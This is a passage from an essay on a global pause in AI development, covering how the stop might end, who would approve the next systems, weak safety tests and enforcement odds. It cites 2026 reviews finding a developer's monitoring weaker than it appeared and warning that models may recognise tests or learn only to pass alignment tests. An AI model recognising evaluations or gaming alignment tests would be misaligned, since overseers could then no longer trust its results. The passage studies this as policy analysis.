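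Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that alignment research would be a good use of the time, because they think the problem is too hard for people of today's intelligence. They would use a long stop to make humans smarter and leave alignment to those smarter people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than ten years, since it would mean developing the techniques, applying them and then waiting for the enhanced people to do the research. The plan would also raise serious ethical questions about how to treat them.

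A faster route might be whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a person's brain in software accurately enough to preserve how the person thinks and what they want. An emulation could run quickly and in many copies. But Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

He would rather use AI to do alignment research, because skilled human researchers are few and slow. This would require a less complete stop, since researchers would need capable models and enough compute to run a great many copies of them. Outside observers would find it hard to tell whether the copies were making AI safer or more powerful. A government that shut down every large data centre would avoid this problem, but would have to rely on human researchers alone.

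### Who would end it, and on what evidence

A stop could end when a fixed term runs out, when scientists and the public agree that it should, or when a developer shows that its next system is safe. A fixed term is the simplest, but it would end the stop regardless of what researchers have learned.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes ending a stop once there is scientific consensus and public support, so the decision could take account of new evidence. But somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. A panel of AI company researchers and a panel of their critics might never reach the same conclusion. Public opinion could also turn against AI because of lost jobs, and keep the stop in place long after researchers had solved alignment. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to demand near-unanimity or a formal proof of safety. He estimates a 0.1%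 chance each year of some other catastrophe fatal to civilisation, so waiting thirty years for such a proof would carry a risk of about 3%.

Carlsmith prefers a series of approvals, in which developers prove each new level of AI safe before building the next. Officials could relax the standard slightly if secret projects were catching up. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's confidential evidence without passing it to competitors. This would be much harder for an international body. If an inspector secretly worked for China, for example, American methods might reach a hidden Chinese project and shorten the time the stop could last. Countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would then lose its advantage. Carlsmith hopes AI could eventually help check safety without revealing secrets, but offers no complete solution.

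Any series of approvals also depends on tests that can distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. One of Bostrom's models includes deliberately crude tests, which a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. If evaluators start out thinking a system is equally likely to be either one, five passes in a row make them only 64% confident that it is the safer one. Such tests can catch a terrible system, but they are little help in judging whether a fairly good one is good enough.

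Real assessments have a similar weakness. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its models as of mid-July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that estimate in October.

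Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples the company left out of the public version.

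This evidence is troubling for anyone who wants safety tests to decide when a stop ends. Officials would be deciding whether to allow a more capable system, so they could not rely on models being too weak to do much harm. They would need the kind of evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have found stronger evidence. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

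METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore had to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR found difficult. A rival government would be unlikely to trust that judgement if the result decided whether a global stop should end.

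Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, points out that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that scientists can develop common standards. A stop would give scientists time to develop them, but ending it on the basis of tests would not be safe until they had done so.

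### A stop that never ends, or ends too soon

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares the decision to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who balks at the edge may decide "not today" every time. The people in charge would tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so they might always prefer to wait a little longer. Under a strictly enforced global agreement, no country could go ahead and show the others the benefits.

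Carlsmith also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that governments could enforce a permanent stop. If a stop had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, because a new government withdrew or a secret project succeeded, it would have a 12% chance of lasting twenty years. Even at 5% a year, it would be more likely than not to fail within that time.

A stop that lasts too long is also easier to correct than one that ends too soon. Governments can still end it, although they cannot bring back the people who died in the meantime. If they end a stop too soon and lose control of a superintelligence, they may never regain it. This is a good reason to prefer a stop that is somewhat too long, unless the government enforcing it has become a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

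How long a stop lasts would depend largely on how its members settle disagreements about extending it. Suppose that five governments share control of a stop, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to extend it. If all five must agree to an extension, the stop has only a 33% chance of continuing. If all five must agree to end it, the stop is almost certain to continue, and a single government could keep it in place indefinitely. Requiring four of the five to agree to an extension would give the stop a 74% chance of continuing, and no government could end or prolong it alone.
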